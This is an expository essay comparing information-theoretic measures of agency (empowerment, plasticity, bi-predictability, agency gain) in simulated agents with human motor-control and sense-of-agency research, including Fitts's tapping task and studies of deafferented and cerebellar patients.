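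Empowerment is meant to be independent of the agent's controller. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) compares measuring it to removing the controller and studying the "empty shell" that remains, the agent's body. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) treats empowerment as a property of the body and its environment rather than a score for a particular controller.

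Knowledge matters if an agent tries to increase its own empowerment. In a simulation by Klyubin and colleagues, a controller could push a cart left or right, with a pole hinged to the top of the cart. The controller chose whichever push led to higher ten-step empowerment, which kept the pole balanced even though nobody had given it that goal. Once a pole at rest leans too far, no sequence of pushes can change where it ends up, so empowerment falls to zero.

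The researchers calculated the controller's choices from the exact equations of the cart and pole. A controller with the wrong equations would have the same empowerment but might well let the pole fall. *Empowerment*, an introduction by Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), therefore distinguishes an agent's actual empowerment from the agent's own estimate of it, which a poor model of the world can distort.

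Like mutual information, empowerment ignores goals. Suppose a prisoner has a typewriter with 26 letters. In a hundred keystrokes he can produce any of 26¹⁰⁰ pages, which gives him about 470 bits of empowerment. A key to the cell door would add one bit in the same few minutes, because he could leave the door open or shut, but most prisoners would rather have the key. A longer time horizon would favour the key, since there is far more to do outside, but the measure provides no reason to choose one horizon over another.

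### Plasticity

Empowerment is how much an agent can influence what it observes. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) defines its counterpart, plasticity, as how much what an agent observes influences what it does. A clockwork toy that walks straight ahead whatever is in front of it has no plasticity. The paper measures both quantities by directed information, a version of mutual information that counts only the information earlier events provide about later ones.

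"Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment" proves that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment. In two-player poker, for example, the influence of Alice's bets on Bob's is both Alice's empowerment and Bob's plasticity. The paper also proves that an agent can't maximise both quantities over the same period. For example, a mouse moves through a row of rooms, each with a lever and a light. In the first room the lever does nothing and the light changes at random, so the mouse gets the most new information there and can have the most plasticity. In the last room the lever controls the light completely, so the mouse can have the most empowerment, but the light gives it no new information.

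Abel and colleagues speculate that a system is an agent if and only if it has some plasticity (its observations influence its actions) and some empowerment (its actions influence its observations). A thermostat in a draughty house would qualify. They also show that plasticity is always zero in a fully deterministic environment, because nothing there could have turned out differently. A robot that finds its way through a maze by sight would therefore stop being an agent if an engineer removed every source of chance from the maze. They suggest that measuring the influence of observations on an agent's memory or beliefs, instead of its actions, could avoid this problem, because even a deterministic world can look random to an agent that forgets.

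More plasticity doesn't always mean more agency. Someone who tosses a coin at every corner to decide whether to turn left or right has a plasticity of one bit per corner. Lucas and Precup (2026), in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, worked out how simulated agents would behave if they tried to maximise plasticity. One agent could cross a bridge to a room where it could move freely, but it headed for a room across another bridge, where every action sent it to a random cell.

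In a simpler world with two states and two actions, the agent reached about 0.92 bits of plasticity and zero empowerment. This empowerment figure measures what the agent exercised, not the most it could have had. It was zero because the agent's actions depended entirely on its state and so carried no information of their own.

### Bi-predictability

Neither measure takes account of how well an agent predicts. The ratio proposed in *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, called bi-predictability, is meant to do so:

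P = I(S,A;S′) / (H(S) + H(A) + H(S′)),

where S is the agent's state, A its action and S′ the next state. P is high if the state and action reveal a lot about what happens next, and the next state reveals a lot about what led to it.

P can't exceed 0.5, because the information that two variables share can't exceed the uncertainty of either one. Acting usually lowers this limit. Suppose each state has 4 bits of uncertainty. Without actions, P is at most 4/(4 + 4) = 0.5. If the action adds 2 bits, P is at most 4/(4 + 2 + 4) = 0.4, and if it adds 4 bits, P is at most 4/(4 + 4 + 4) ≈ 0.33.

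P averaged about 0.47 in 600 simulations of a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from another) and 0.33 in trained agents controlling HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. Since the pendulum scores higher than the trained agents, P can't be a measure of how much agency a system has.

The paper instead counts a system as having agency if it meets three further conditions. Its state must not fully determine its actions, its actions must affect what happens next, and it must be harder to predict in one direction of time than in the other. The first condition seems wrong because it excludes a chess program that always plays the move it rates highest.

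The figure of 0.33 may also result largely from how the researchers calculated it. They sorted each of the runner's 17 state variables into three levels, which allows about 129 million combinations, and estimated probabilities from windows of only 300 steps. They grouped the variables by body part and considered the estimates reliable. But if almost every step in a window had a unique state, action and next state, P would be about ⅓ even if the actions had no effect. Recomputing P with each action paired with the outcome of a randomly chosen step would show how much of the figure comes from this effect.

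P may be more useful for detecting disturbances. The researchers disturbed the runners in eight ways, for example by increasing gravity or adding noise to their sensors. Monitoring P and three related quantities detected 89% of the disturbances, compared with 44% for monitoring the runners' rewards, although tracking four quantities also creates more chances for false alarms.

They also computed P for conversations between language models. It correlated with a standard measure of similarity in meaning in 29 of 34 sets of conversations, but with another model's quality ratings in only 15, which suggests that a conversation can be coherent without being good.

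The calculation of P uses only a record of states, actions and outcomes, so it measures how well an observer with that record could predict what happens, not whether the agent itself predicts anything. The rewired robot could have a high P while being wrong about what every button does.

### Agency gain

Agency gain does depend on what a system has learned to predict. Ye (2026), in *From Prediction to Self*, trains two predictors that draw on the same memory, only one of which also receives the agent's action. Then

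agency gain = error without the action − error with the action.

Suppose an agent raises or lowers a signal by 2 at random at each step, and the signal is otherwise perfectly predictable. The best prediction without the action as input is the midpoint, which always has a squared error of 4. A predictor that receives the action as input and has learned its effect makes no error, so the agency gain is 4. If it hasn't learned the effect, the gain is zero.

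Ye's agent was a small neural network that received four noisy, wave-like signals and could act on one of them. When Ye trained the agent directly to increase agency gain, its actions became almost constant. Over five runs, the predictor given the action did about 5% worse on average than the one without it.

Ye's explanation is that agency gain rewards variation in an agent's actions. If the agent in the example always raises the signal by 2, the predictor that doesn't know the action soon learns to add 2, and the gain falls to zero. This doesn't explain why training led to a constant action. Training probably kept pushing the action away from the uninformed predictor's prediction until the action reached an extreme and stayed there while the predictor learned to account for it.

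A different method worked, in which the network compared four possible actions at each step and took the one for which the two predictors' outputs differed most. Whenever the uninformed predictor began predicting as if the network would take one particular action, a different action would presumably make the outputs differ more, so the network kept varying its actions. Giving a predictor the action then reduced the prediction error by 84%.

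But varied actions needn't be purposeful. When the network acted at random early in one run, knowing the action reduced the error by 99%, more than after training. Ye therefore adds a second test, which replaces the informed predictor's copy of the action with zero and measures how much its error grows. After training with the successful method, the error grew about 17-fold. This test isn't enough by itself either, because the error grew about 141-fold under another training method that produced a constant action, which the predictor had come to rely on.

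The agency gain also depends on the size of an action's effect. If the agent in the example moved the signal by 0.2 instead of 2, its gain would be 0.04 instead of 4, even though its knowledge and precision would be the same. Ye therefore relies on comparisons within the same set-up.

Agency gain can also miss differences in what an agent senses about itself. An extra input that recorded the network's recent actions barely changed the gain. But in another experiment, the same kind of input made recent actions easier to detect from the network's memory. Just after an action, a simple test detected that the network had recently acted 57% of the time with the input, compared with 12% without it.

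### A precise novice and a clumsy veteran

Two invented robots show how much these measures can disagree. Both have four buttons for moving one cell on a grid, and both start every trial from the same cell. Novice's buttons always work, but it has no idea which button goes in which direction. Veteran knows exactly what its buttons do, but a fault replaces half its moves with a random one of the four. Suppose both robots press buttons at random while we measure them, and we then ask each to move in a particular direction:

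| | Novice | Veteran |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 2 bits | 0.45 bits |
| Plasticity | 0 | 0 |
| Bi-predictability | 0.5 | 0.11 |
| Agency gain | 0 | 0.25 |
| Moves in the requested direction | 25% | 62.5% |

Both agents have zero plasticity because they ignore their sensors and press buttons at random. For agency gain, the error is the squared distance in cells between the predicted and actual positions. The best prediction that doesn't use the chosen button is the starting cell, which gives an error of 1. Veteran predicts the average result of its move, half a cell in the chosen direction, which reduces the error to 0.75.

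Novice scores higher on empowerment and bi-predictability, while Veteran scores higher on agency gain and success rate. Novice needs to try only three of its four buttons to work out what they all do. That would raise its agency gain to 1 and its success rate to 100%, without changing its empowerment or bi-predictability. Veteran can't improve by learning, because it already knows everything about its buttons. In this example, empowerment reflects what each robot's body makes possible, and agency gain reflects how much of that the robot already understands.

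Wrong beliefs can be worse than no beliefs. If Novice mistook every direction for its opposite, its predictions would always be off by two cells. Its agency gain would be 1 − 4 = −3, and it would never move in the requested direction, but it would still have 2 bits of empowerment.

### Testing a measure of agency

Simulations can show whether a measure behaves as intended. For example, a programmer can hide a box from an agent, leave everything else the same and check whether empowerment falls. Simulations can also expose flaws that are hard to see in a formula, such as when a measure favors a random room or a constant action. But they can't show that a number measures agency unless researchers have a separate standard of agency to compare it with.

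One such standard is how often an agent achieves its goals. Klyubin and colleagues made a related comparison in a maze of 100 cells. Cells with high ten-step empowerment tended to be a short average distance from all the others, which made them good starting points when the destination could be anywhere. They note that average distance would be a poor guide if the agent had to avoid a predator. Empowerment could still reflect the danger, because a dead agent's actions have no effect.

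This comparison ranks places for a single agent, but the claim that agency comes in degrees requires comparisons between agents. A better test would be to give many agents the same goals and check whether those with higher scores achieve more of them. The result would still depend on which goals researchers chose and where they drew the boundary between each agent and its environment.

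## Laboratory experiments on movement and the feeling of control

A programmer can look up what a simulated agent sensed, what it predicted and what command it sent to its motors. Researchers who study people and monkeys have much less access to this information, so they change one part of a task, such as the width of a target or the delay before someone sees their own hand move, and use the results to infer what they can't observe directly.

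### The cost of precision

In *The Information Capacity of the Human Motor System*, Fitts (1954) used a tapping task to measure how long precise movements take. Sixteen male students tapped two metal plates in turn with a light stylus, scoring as many hits as they could but putting accuracy before speed. The plates were between a quarter of an inch and two inches wide, and their centres were between two and sixteen inches apart. The students missed on only 1.2% of taps, because they slowed down when the task was harder.

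Fitts's index of difficulty, log₂(2 × distance / width), depends only on the ratio of distance to width. A target that is half as far away and half as wide should therefore take the same time to hit. The results came very close to this:

| Distance | Width | Difficulty | Time per tap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 inches | 1 inch | 5 bits | 0.481 s |
| 8 inches | ½ inch | 5 bits | 0.469 s |
| 4 inches | ¼ inch | 5 bits | 0.484 s |
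| 16 inches | ¼ inch | 7 bits | 0.731 s |
| 2 inches | 2 inches | 1 bit | 0.180 s |

Five bits in 0.481 seconds is 10.4 bits per second. The rate was between 9.4 and 11.5 bits per second in fifteen of the sixteen combinations of distance and width. In the other, which had the widest plates at the shortest distance, the rate was 5.6 and the students never missed.

Ten bits per second is 2 bits every fifth of a second. By the data-rate theorem, balancing a metre-long stick takes about 0.9 bits in that time, and balancing a ten-centimetre stick takes about 2.9. The comparison is rough, since Fitts admitted that the factor of 2 in his formula was partly arbitrary, but it fits the common experience that people can balance a broom but not a pencil.

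Fitts also tried a stylus that weighed a pound, sixteen times as much as the first. Tapping the one-inch plates sixteen inches apart took 0.526 seconds with the heavier stylus, instead of 0.481. If the students' strength had been the main limit, the extra weight should have slowed them much more. Fitts thought the limit was probably how fast the brain can monitor the results of a movement while organising the next one.

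The limit Fitts measured may be partly a limit on sensing. Fitts accepted this, and wrote that nobody can study the motor system through behaviour in isolation from the senses that guide it. The students in his experiment could see the plates and feel their arms throughout. This classic measure of motor precision therefore also reflects how well people sense and predict.

### Why fast movements are less accurate

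One reason for the trade-off between speed and accuracy is that larger motor commands are noisier. Suppose each command to the arm is typically off by 10% of its size. A single command to move the hand 20 centimetres then typically misses by 2 centimetres. Using four commands of 5 centimetres takes longer, but each is typically off by only half a centimetre. If these errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the hand typically ends up 1 centimetre from the target.

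If each command were instead off by 2 centimetres whatever its size, four commands together would typically miss by 4 centimetres, and one quick movement would be better. Motor neurons, the nerve cells that drive the muscles, are closer to the first case. The variation in their firing rises with their average rate and is typically 10 to 25% of it.

The minimum-variance theory of movement builds on the fact that larger motor commands are noisier. According to the theory, the brain chooses the movement that will make the final position of the hand or eye vary least, given the time available. Simulations based on this assumption reproduce the relation between difficulty and time that Fitts found. The theory also explains why people move smoothly, with a speed that rises and falls in a bell-shaped curve, because abrupt changes of speed need large and therefore noisy commands. Older theories produced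 the same curve by assuming that the brain minimises jerkiness, but they didn't explain why it would do so.

If the theory is right, people plan around their own imprecision, so they must know something about it. That knowledge seems incomplete. When people choose where to aim, they allow for the size of their past errors but act as if the errors were equally large in every direction, even when they aren't.

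### Where the errors come from

A hand can miss a cup because the brain misjudged where the cup was, because it prepared the wrong command, or because the muscles didn't carry out the command exactly. Experiments have found evidence for all three causes, and how much each contributes depends on the task.

*The role of execution noise in movement variability* (2004) attributes much of the variability in arm movements to the muscles and the nerves that drive them. The researchers could explain the scatter they observed by noise in execution, but not by noise in planning. They had to include in their model noise that grows with the motor command, noise that doesn't, and variation in how long the command lasts.

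But commands also vary before they reach the muscles. Van Beers (2009) cites work by Churchland and colleagues (2006) as evidence of random noise in the brain areas that prepare movements. Van Beers separates this noise from systematic planning errors, which shift the average end point away from the target. Such errors are common when people can't see their hand, perhaps because the arm has complicated mechanics and many muscles to coordinate. Learning may also add to the scatter, if people correct for their last error when it was only random.

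Eye movements can give a very different result. In smooth pursuit, the eyes follow a moving target. In *A sensory source for motor variation*, Leslie Osborne, William Bialek and colleagues repeatedly showed primates the same target motion and measured how the paths of their eyes differed. Errors in the animals' estimates of features such as the target's speed and direction could account for nearly 92% of the variance. Lisberger, who worked on the study, gives the basketball foul shot as an everyday example in UCSF's *Noise affects how brain directs body move* (2005). A player who misjudges the distance to the hoop will miss even if their arm moves exactly as they intended.

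Because sensory errors account for 92% of the variance, removing them would reduce the typical deviation of the eyes by about 72% (√0.08 ≈ 0.28), while removing all the other errors would reduce it by only about 4% (√0.92 ≈ 0.96). Better eye muscles could therefore make an animal almost no more accurate at this task.

These findings are compatible if the main source of error differs between movements. Someone reaching for a stationary object has plenty of time to see where it is, whereas pursuit depends on a quick estimate of how something is moving. In other tasks, both sensing and execution contribute to error. Van Beers (2007) concludes in *The sources of variability in saccadic eye movements* that sensing, planning and execution all contribute to variation in saccades. *Interacting noise sources shape patterns of arm movement variability in three-dimensional space* (2010) found that the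 end points of three-dimensional reaches scattered mostly in depth, the direction in which visual errors should be largest. Noise in execution added scatter that depended on the direction of the reach.

A poor score for motor precision may reflect poor eyesight or poor planning. Suppose two players' darts both scatter with a variance of 25 square centimetres. For the first player, 16 of this comes from misjudging where the board is and 9 from the arm. For the second, these figures are reversed. Nobody could tell the players apart by looking at the board. But if both put on glasses that halve their typical visual error, and so quarter its variance, the first player's total variance falls to 4 + 9 = 13 and the second's only to 2.25 + 16 = 18.25.

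Sensing, prediction and precision can therefore be separate capacities even though the usual scores for them overlap. If an experimenter found that people with steadier hands achieved more of their goals, they would need a test like the one with the glasses before concluding that steadiness was the reason.

### Keeping track of a hand in the dark

An efference copy is a copy of a motor command that goes to the forward model. Every time the eyes move, the image on the retina shifts, yet the world doesn't appear to jump. In the nineteenth century, Hermann von Helmholtz suggested that the brain uses its command to the eyes to predict the shift and discount it. When someone gently presses the side of one eye through the lid, the eye moves without the usual command, and the scene does seem to move.

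Predictions also help an agent work out what its body is currently doing, which Wolpert calls state estimation in *Computational approaches to motor control*. In 1995, Wolpert and colleagues studied this by having people move a hand in the dark. The participants saw where the hand was at the start, moved it unseen until they heard a tone, and then indicated where they thought it was. They tended to overestimate how far it had moved. Both the overestimate and the scatter of their estimates grew for about a second, after which the overestimate shrank and the scatter levelled off.

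Some invented numbers show why the scatter might behave like this. Suppose that predicting the hand's position from the last command adds a variance of 2 at each step, and that a reading from the muscles and joints has a variance of 4. The person has just seen their hand, so they start with no uncertainty:

| Variance of the estimate after | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
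| Prediction alone | 2 | 4 | 6 | 20 |
| Latest reading alone | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Both, weighted by reliability | 1.33 | 1.82 | 1.95 | 2.00 |

If people used prediction alone, their uncertainty would keep growing, and if they used only the latest reading, it would stay constant. Uncertainty rises and then levels off only when they combine the two, which also gives a better estimate at every step than either source alone. Combining them can also explain the overestimate. People rely mainly on prediction at first, so if their forward model exaggerates the effect of their commands, their estimate will be too large. They correct it as more readings arrive.

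This experiment supports a forward model because a calculation that includes one fits the errors people make. It didn't observe the forward model directly, and a different mechanism might produce the same errors.

Adaptation also provides evidence of prediction. When people sit on a slowly rotating platform and reach in the dark for a target that has just disappeared, the rotation pushes their hand off course. After about forty reaches, they are almost as accurate as before the rotation started. When the platform stops, their reaches go wrong again, although nothing is pushing the hand. They have evidently learned to allow for the force before they feel it, since someone who only reacted to the push would have reached normally once it was gone.

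The after-effect doesn't show whether they updated a forward model and worked out new commands from it, or just learned new commands. Studies of people with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that seems to be important for a forward model's predictions, test this more directly.

### The comparator account

The same mechanism may explain why people feel in control of what they do. According to the comparator account, the larger the mismatch between predicted and actual sensations, the less in control a person feels.

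When people press a key and hear a tone a quarter of a second later, they judge the press to have happened slightly later than it did and the tone slightly earlier, so the two seem closer together. This doesn't happen when something else moves their finger. That fits the comparator account, because a passive movement has no command and so no efference copy. But the effect can also depend on what happens after the press. If the tone follows only some presses, the perceived time of the press may shift only when the tone occurs, so the brain must sometimes adjust its impression of the press afterwards.

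The comparator account also has trouble explaining why people feel anything when they succeed. A perfect match produces no error signal, and it isn't obvious why that absence should produce a feeling. An adult's steps match their predictions almost perfectly, yet most people barely notice themselves walking. A beginner on the guitar, whose fingers keep missing the strings, may be much more aware of trying to control them. One possible fix is that the feeling depends on how quickly the person reduces the mismatch, which would allow for some error at the start.

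### Feeling in control when someone else helps

Experimenters can test whether the feeling of control comes from the match or from the result by changing one without the other. *Comparing Metacognitive Representations of Bodily and External Agency* (Charalampaki, Maurer and colleagues, 2025) describes how Metcalfe and Greene did this in 2007. People moved a cursor to touch targets travelling down a screen. In some trials, the experimenters added "turbulence", so the cursor no longer went exactly where the player moved it. In others, the computer counted "magic" hits on targets the player hadn't touched.

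Without any interference, players felt more in control the more targets they hit. When the experimenters interfered, players' ratings of control depended on how closely what they saw matched what they did, regardless of how many targets they seemed to hit. Players who benefited from magic hits didn't take full credit for them. A follow-up experiment in 2013 varied both the turbulence and the chance that a target would explode when touched. Both affected the ratings, but turbulence had the larger effect.

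Other experiments have found that people can feel in control despite the mismatch if they succeed. In a 2015 experiment by Wen and colleagues, people steered a moving dot towards a target, and the computer sometimes helped them reach it by ignoring some of their commands. When the dot also responded after a long delay, people's sense of control reflected whether they succeeded. Kumar and Srinivasan found in 2014 that people who reached their goal rated their control without regard to how well they had moved, whereas people who missed paid more attention to whether the movement on the screen matched their own.

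These findings fit together if people use whatever evidence is clearest. Turbulence is easy to notice as it happens. With a long delay, it is hard to tell which of the dot's movements came from which command, so the result may be the best evidence left.

### A virtual hand that lags

Experimenters can adjust delays more finely than turbulence. In *Judgments of agency are affected by sensory noise without recruiting metacognitive processing* (Constant, Salomon and Filevich, 2022), participants bent and straightened an index finger that they couldn't see. A virtual hand on a screen copied the movement, either immediately or after a delay of 70, 100 or 200 milliseconds. After each of 480 movements, participants rated their control over the virtual hand from 1 to 6.

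Among the 40 people in the main analysis, each extra 100 milliseconds of delay lowered the rating by about 1 point when the virtual hand was brightly lit. When it was dim, the same delay lowered the rating by only about 0.6 points. The dim light didn't change how closely the virtual hand followed the finger. It just made the delay harder to see. (The researchers left out seven people whose performance hadn't suffered in dim light, but including them made little difference.)

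One explanation is that people allow for how unreliable their senses are. Suppose someone thinks they have lost control if the delay is more than 100 milliseconds, and a movement seems 200 milliseconds late. If their typical error in judging delays is 100 milliseconds, they can be about 84% sure that the delay was over the limit. If dim light raises that error to 200 milliseconds, they can be only about 69% sure, so they should give a less extreme rating.

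The other explanation is that people rate how late the hand seemed, without allowing for how well they could see it. In the example, the delay seems 100 milliseconds over the limit in either light. The ratings can still differ if people compare dim movements with other dim movements. Apparent delays vary more in dim light, so the same delay is a smaller part of the range and changes the rating less.

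The second explanation fitted the ratings better for 38 of the 40 people. When the same people instead watched two movements, chose the one they had controlled better and rated their confidence in the choice, the first explanation fitted better for 24 people and the second for 13, with neither clearly better for the other three. So people can take their uncertainty into account when judging whether they were in control, but they don't seem to do so when they report how much control they felt. Constant and colleagues suggest that this might help explain why some people with schizophrenia make confident mistakes about what they have caused, if the signals they rely on are unusually noisy.

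### Control of the arm and control of the ball

If the feeling of control had a single source, people who were good at noticing interference with their movements should also be good at noticing interference with the results. Charalampaki and colleagues tested something close to this with a virtual game in which participants swung a ball on a rope around a pole to hit a target. They threw the ball by moving a lever they couldn't see. In each trial they made two throws, and for one of them the screen showed either the lever at the wrong angle or the ball on the wrong path. The ball still hit or missed as it really would have. Participants then chose the throw they had controlled better and rated their confidence.

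The researchers kept adjusting the size of the interference so that people would choose correctly about 71% of the time. They could then compare how well confidence distinguished right choices from wrong ones for the lever and the ball. On a scale where 1 means people's confidence used all the information their choices did, the 40 participants averaged 0.84 for the lever and 0.82 for the ball. But a person's score on one hardly predicted their score on the other (correlation 0.06, 95% confidence interval −0.26 to 0.36). Brain recordings also differed between the two kinds of trial.

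This is suggestive but weak evidence that people monitor their body and the results of their actions separately. The researchers chose the number of participants to detect a difference between averages, which takes fewer people than measuring a correlation. Measurement error also makes correlations look smaller. If it accounted for half the variation in each set of scores, a true correlation of 0.5 would show up as about 0.25, well within the interval.

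### Graded feelings and graded capacities

In all these experiments, the feeling of control seems to vary by degrees, as expected if it depends on the size of a mismatch. But a scale from 1 to 6 encourages people to give graded answers. Average ratings would also fall smoothly if each movement felt either fully controlled or not controlled at all, and longer delays made movements feel uncontrolled more often. Constant and colleagues can't rule this out by comparing their two explanations, because both assume that the feeling varies in strength.

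The feeling of control is poor evidence that agency comes in degrees, even if the feeling itself does. Dimming the light changed people's ratings without changing what they could do. A virtual hand that lags by 200 milliseconds can still reach every position the person's finger can, so the person could make it end up bent or straight every time. Yet in bright light the lag lowered people's ratings by about 2 points. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, people could feel more in control because a computer had overruled them.

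Fitts's results are better evidence for graded agency, because they measure what people did. As the targets became smaller or further apart, the students needed a little more time for each extra bit of difficulty, rather than suddenly becoming unable to hit them.

The feeling of control may still contribute to control. Someone who notices that a cursor is lagging can slow down to see the result of each movement before starting the next, while someone who doesn't notice will keep overshooting. In that case the feeling is useful to the extent that it is accurate, and the experiments show that people can feel more or less control than they have.

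### Babies who discover that they can move a mobile

The adults in these experiments already knew that their movements have effects. Kelso argues in *On the Self-Organizing Origins of Agency* that babies discover this suddenly.

The main evidence comes from an experiment that Carolyn Rovee and a colleague first carried out. They tied a ribbon from the ankle of a three- or four-month-old baby to a mobile hanging over the cot, so that the mobile moved whenever the baby kicked. Within a few minutes, the babies were kicking three or four times as often as other babies who saw and heard the same things without causing them. This comparison helps rule out the possibility that the babies kicked more only because the moving mobile excited them. When the experimenters untied the ribbon, the babies gradually kicked less.

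In Kelso's explanation, a baby first kicks for no particular reason, and the mobile moves. The baby enjoys this and kicks more, which moves the mobile more. Kelso argues that this positive feedback abruptly changes how the baby and the mobile move together, much as water turns to ice, and that at this point the baby realises it can make things happen. A mathematical model with one equation each for the leg, the mobile and the connection between them produces a similar rise and fall in kicking.

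The counts of kicks don't show that the change is abrupt. If moving the mobile raised a baby's kicking rate by 30% each minute, the rate would rise 3.7-fold in five minutes without any jump. Averages over many babies can't show an abrupt change either, because sudden changes at different times average out to a smooth curve. Tying the ribbon also connects the mobile all at once, so a rapid change in behaviour could come from the rapid change in the baby's situation. A better test would use a motorised mobile that responded weakly to kicks at first, and then more and more strongly. If Kelso is right, a baby's kicking should jump when the response passes a certain strength.

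It would also help to know exactly when the mobile moved relative to each kick. The theory is about how the two movements become coordinated, but Kelso noted in 2016 that no study they knew of had recorded this timing.

A baby who kicks more doesn't necessarily have more control, since an excited baby might kick with both legs. When his son Laurent was almost three months old, the developmental psychologist Jean Piaget connected the boy's right arm to a rattle with a string. The first shake startled Laurent, but after two or three he was swinging his right arm regularly while his left hardly moved. This is better evidence of control, because a baby who was merely excited would probably have moved both arms. Laurent seems to have quickly discovered that his arm moved the rattle, though this is one father's account of one baby.

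An agent could make a sudden discovery even if its capacities grow gradually. Novice, the robot with four unfamiliar buttons, could learn what all four did by trying three, without any change to its motors or sensors. Similarly, when a baby discovers that moving its leg moves the mobile, its legs are no steadier than they were a minute earlier. Babies' movements become smoother over months.

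## People who have lost sensation, prediction or movement

Experimenters can blur what healthy people see or delay the sight of their own hands, but they can't take a capacity away altogether, the way illness sometimes does. A few people have lost almost all feeling in their bodies, though their muscles still work. Others can no longer predict their own movements accurately, or can perceive and think but hardly move. How these people manage is evidence of which capacities can substitute for one another, and what is lost when they do.

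### A body without touch or position sense

Ian Waterman, whom researchers call IW, had a viral infection at 19 that destroyed the nerve fibres for touch and for proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are and how they are moving. He lost both senses from the neck down. The nerves that drive his muscles were unharmed, but at first he couldn't control his movements. Over several years he taught himself to move again by watching his limbs and thinking about what they were doing.

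IW still has to think about every action, even sitting, according to *Motor output variability, deafferentation, and putative deficits in kinesthetic reafference*. He plans each movement just before he makes it and checks it by eye. He goes to bed when he has a head cold, because "if he cannot think, he cannot move." Most people can carry a tray across a room while working out what to say to their guests, but IW presumably has to give most of his attention to the tray and his legs.

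In the dark he can't perceive where his trunk and limbs are, but he can still make some movements without seeing them. In *Control of wrist movement in deafferented man*, researchers asked him to bend and straighten his wrist repeatedly without seeing it, and found evidence that he aimed partly for a particular wrist angle and partly for a particular size of movement. If he aimed only for size, each swing would begin where the last one ended, and errors would build up. With a typical error of 5 degrees per swing, the wrist would typically have drifted by 25 degrees after 25 swings. Aiming for an angle limits the drift because muscles resist stretching, rather like springs. A given balance of tension between opposing muscles therefore brings the wrist to roughly the same angle wherever it starts.

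People who have lost sensation can't keep up more complicated movements for long without sight. *The contributions of vision and haptics to reaching and grasping* describes GO, a man whose sensory nerves were badly damaged after influenza. He could tap his fingers and outline shapes while he watched his hands, but could no longer do so after about 30 seconds without sight or touch. We would expect this gradual failure if prediction can fill in for sensing for a while, since prediction errors accumulate until new sensory information corrects them.

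Two other people with the same kind of loss as IW have recovered less. GL, who fell ill at 31, never walked unaided again. She gave up trying because it was so demanding, and found that a wheelchair gave her far more freedom and an almost normal family life. WL has normal muscle strength but has not walked since her illness. IW walked unaided for many years, though he now uses a wheelchair for more than a few metres. He may have recovered more partly because he still has feeling in his neck muscles, while the two women lost sensation from the lower face down. With only three people to compare, the difference could just as easily come from age, temperament or hours of practice.

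GL's decision also shows that using a capacity isn't always worth the effort. If she had kept walking, she would have had more control over her legs, but it would have left her with less control over the rest of her day.

In *Proprioceptive loss and the perception, control and learning of arm movements* (2018), Miall, Kitchen and colleagues tested whether IW, GL and WL could still learn to predict new forces. Each held the handle of a robotic arm and reached quickly for a target 20 centimetres away. A mirror hid the hand, but a cursor showed its position. The robot then began pushing the hand sideways, with a force that increased with the hand's speed. All three corrected their reaches from one attempt to the next, so people can learn to allow for a force on an arm they cannot feel. They differed widely in how fast they learned and how much they retained, which suggests that each had found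 their own way to allow for the force.

With the cursor visible, IW, GL and WL could also tell which way the robot was pushing as well as healthy people could. Without it, they needed a stronger push. It was surprising that they could tell at all without the cursor, so Miall and colleagues tested whether healthy people could judge the direction from head movements alone. They could, about as well as IW, GL and WL had without vision. A push on the arm slightly jolts the head, and the balance organs in the inner ear still work in all three patients. Someone who has lost one source of information may therefore find another that healthy people have no reason to notice.

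IW's loss of sensation below the neck may also have affected his ability to predict movement. Ter Horst, Cole and colleagues (2012) gave him a mental rotation task in *The Effect of Chronic Deafferentation on Mental Imagery*. He was worse than healthy people at imagining movement from the inside and better at picturing it from the outside. The researchers suggest that the brain needs signals from the body to maintain its representation of how the body moves. If so, IW may plan a movement more by picturing himself from the outside than by feeling the movement in advance.

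### Arms that go too far

People with ataxia caused by damage to the cerebellum can feel their limbs and contract their muscles, but when they reach for something, their hand follows a curved path, goes past the target or stops short of it, and they have to correct the movement several times.

The timing of muscle contractions in cerebellar ataxia suggests that the fault lies in prediction. When a healthy person bends an elbow quickly, the biceps pulls the forearm up and the triceps then brakes it. *Cerebellar syndromes*, a review of the symptoms, points out that the triceps starts to contract before the movement has stretched it, so the braking can't be a stretch reflex and the brain must have timed it in advance. In people with cerebellar ataxia, the biceps switches off late and the triceps switches on late.

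In *Predicting and correcting ataxia using a model of cerebellar function*, Bhanpuri, Okamura and Bastian (2014) proposed a more specific fault, that the brain of someone with ataxia has a wrong estimate of the arm's inertia, which is how hard the arm is to speed up or slow down. An underestimate makes the arm overshoot, and an overestimate makes it stop short. Suppose the brain plans a braking force that would stop the arm in 10 centimetres. If the arm's inertia is 20% greater than the brain's estimate, the same force will take 12 centimetres to stop it from the same speed.

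A patient who underestimates how heavy their arm is can overshoot a target. The arm starts slowly, so the patient pushes harder to catch up, then brakes too weakly and notices only after the hand has passed the target. Without the harder push, the hand should stop short, because the initial push was meant for a lighter arm.

Bhanpuri and colleagues tested the idea on ten patients and eleven healthy people, who reached by moving a single joint while wearing a robotic exoskeleton that could apply forces to the arm. A model with a wrong internal estimate reproduced the patients' movements. The researchers also made the healthy people reach like patients, as expected if a mismatch between the expected and the actual arm is enough to cause the errors. They then had the robot compensate for each patient's own mismatch. For example, if someone's brain plans for a lighter arm than they have, the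 robot can help the arm speed up and slow down as if it were lighter. The patients' reaches became more accurate, and an improvement that large would occur less than 2% of the time if the compensation had no effect.

This is unusually direct evidence about prediction, because the researchers changed the arm to fit the patients' prediction rather than changing their brains. But the wrong estimate explains only the bias in the patients' movements, meaning their average error. Ataxic reaches also vary more from one attempt to the next than healthy ones do. If someone's reaches end 3 centimetres too far on average and scatter by 2 centimetres around that point, the typical miss is √(9 + 4), or about 3.6 centimetres. Removing all the bias would reduce the typical miss only to 2 centimetres.

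A follow-up experiment tested whether these patients could still use feedback. In *Cerebellar patients have intact feedback control*, Zimmet, Cao and colleagues (2020) had eleven patients and eleven healthy people move a cursor to follow a dot that wandered unpredictably, so nobody could do well by anticipating it. The patients corrected the errors they saw as strongly as the healthy people did, but later. The best-fitting model included a Smith predictor for the healthy people but not for the patients. A Smith predictor is an engineering method for estimating the present position from delayed readings and recent commands.

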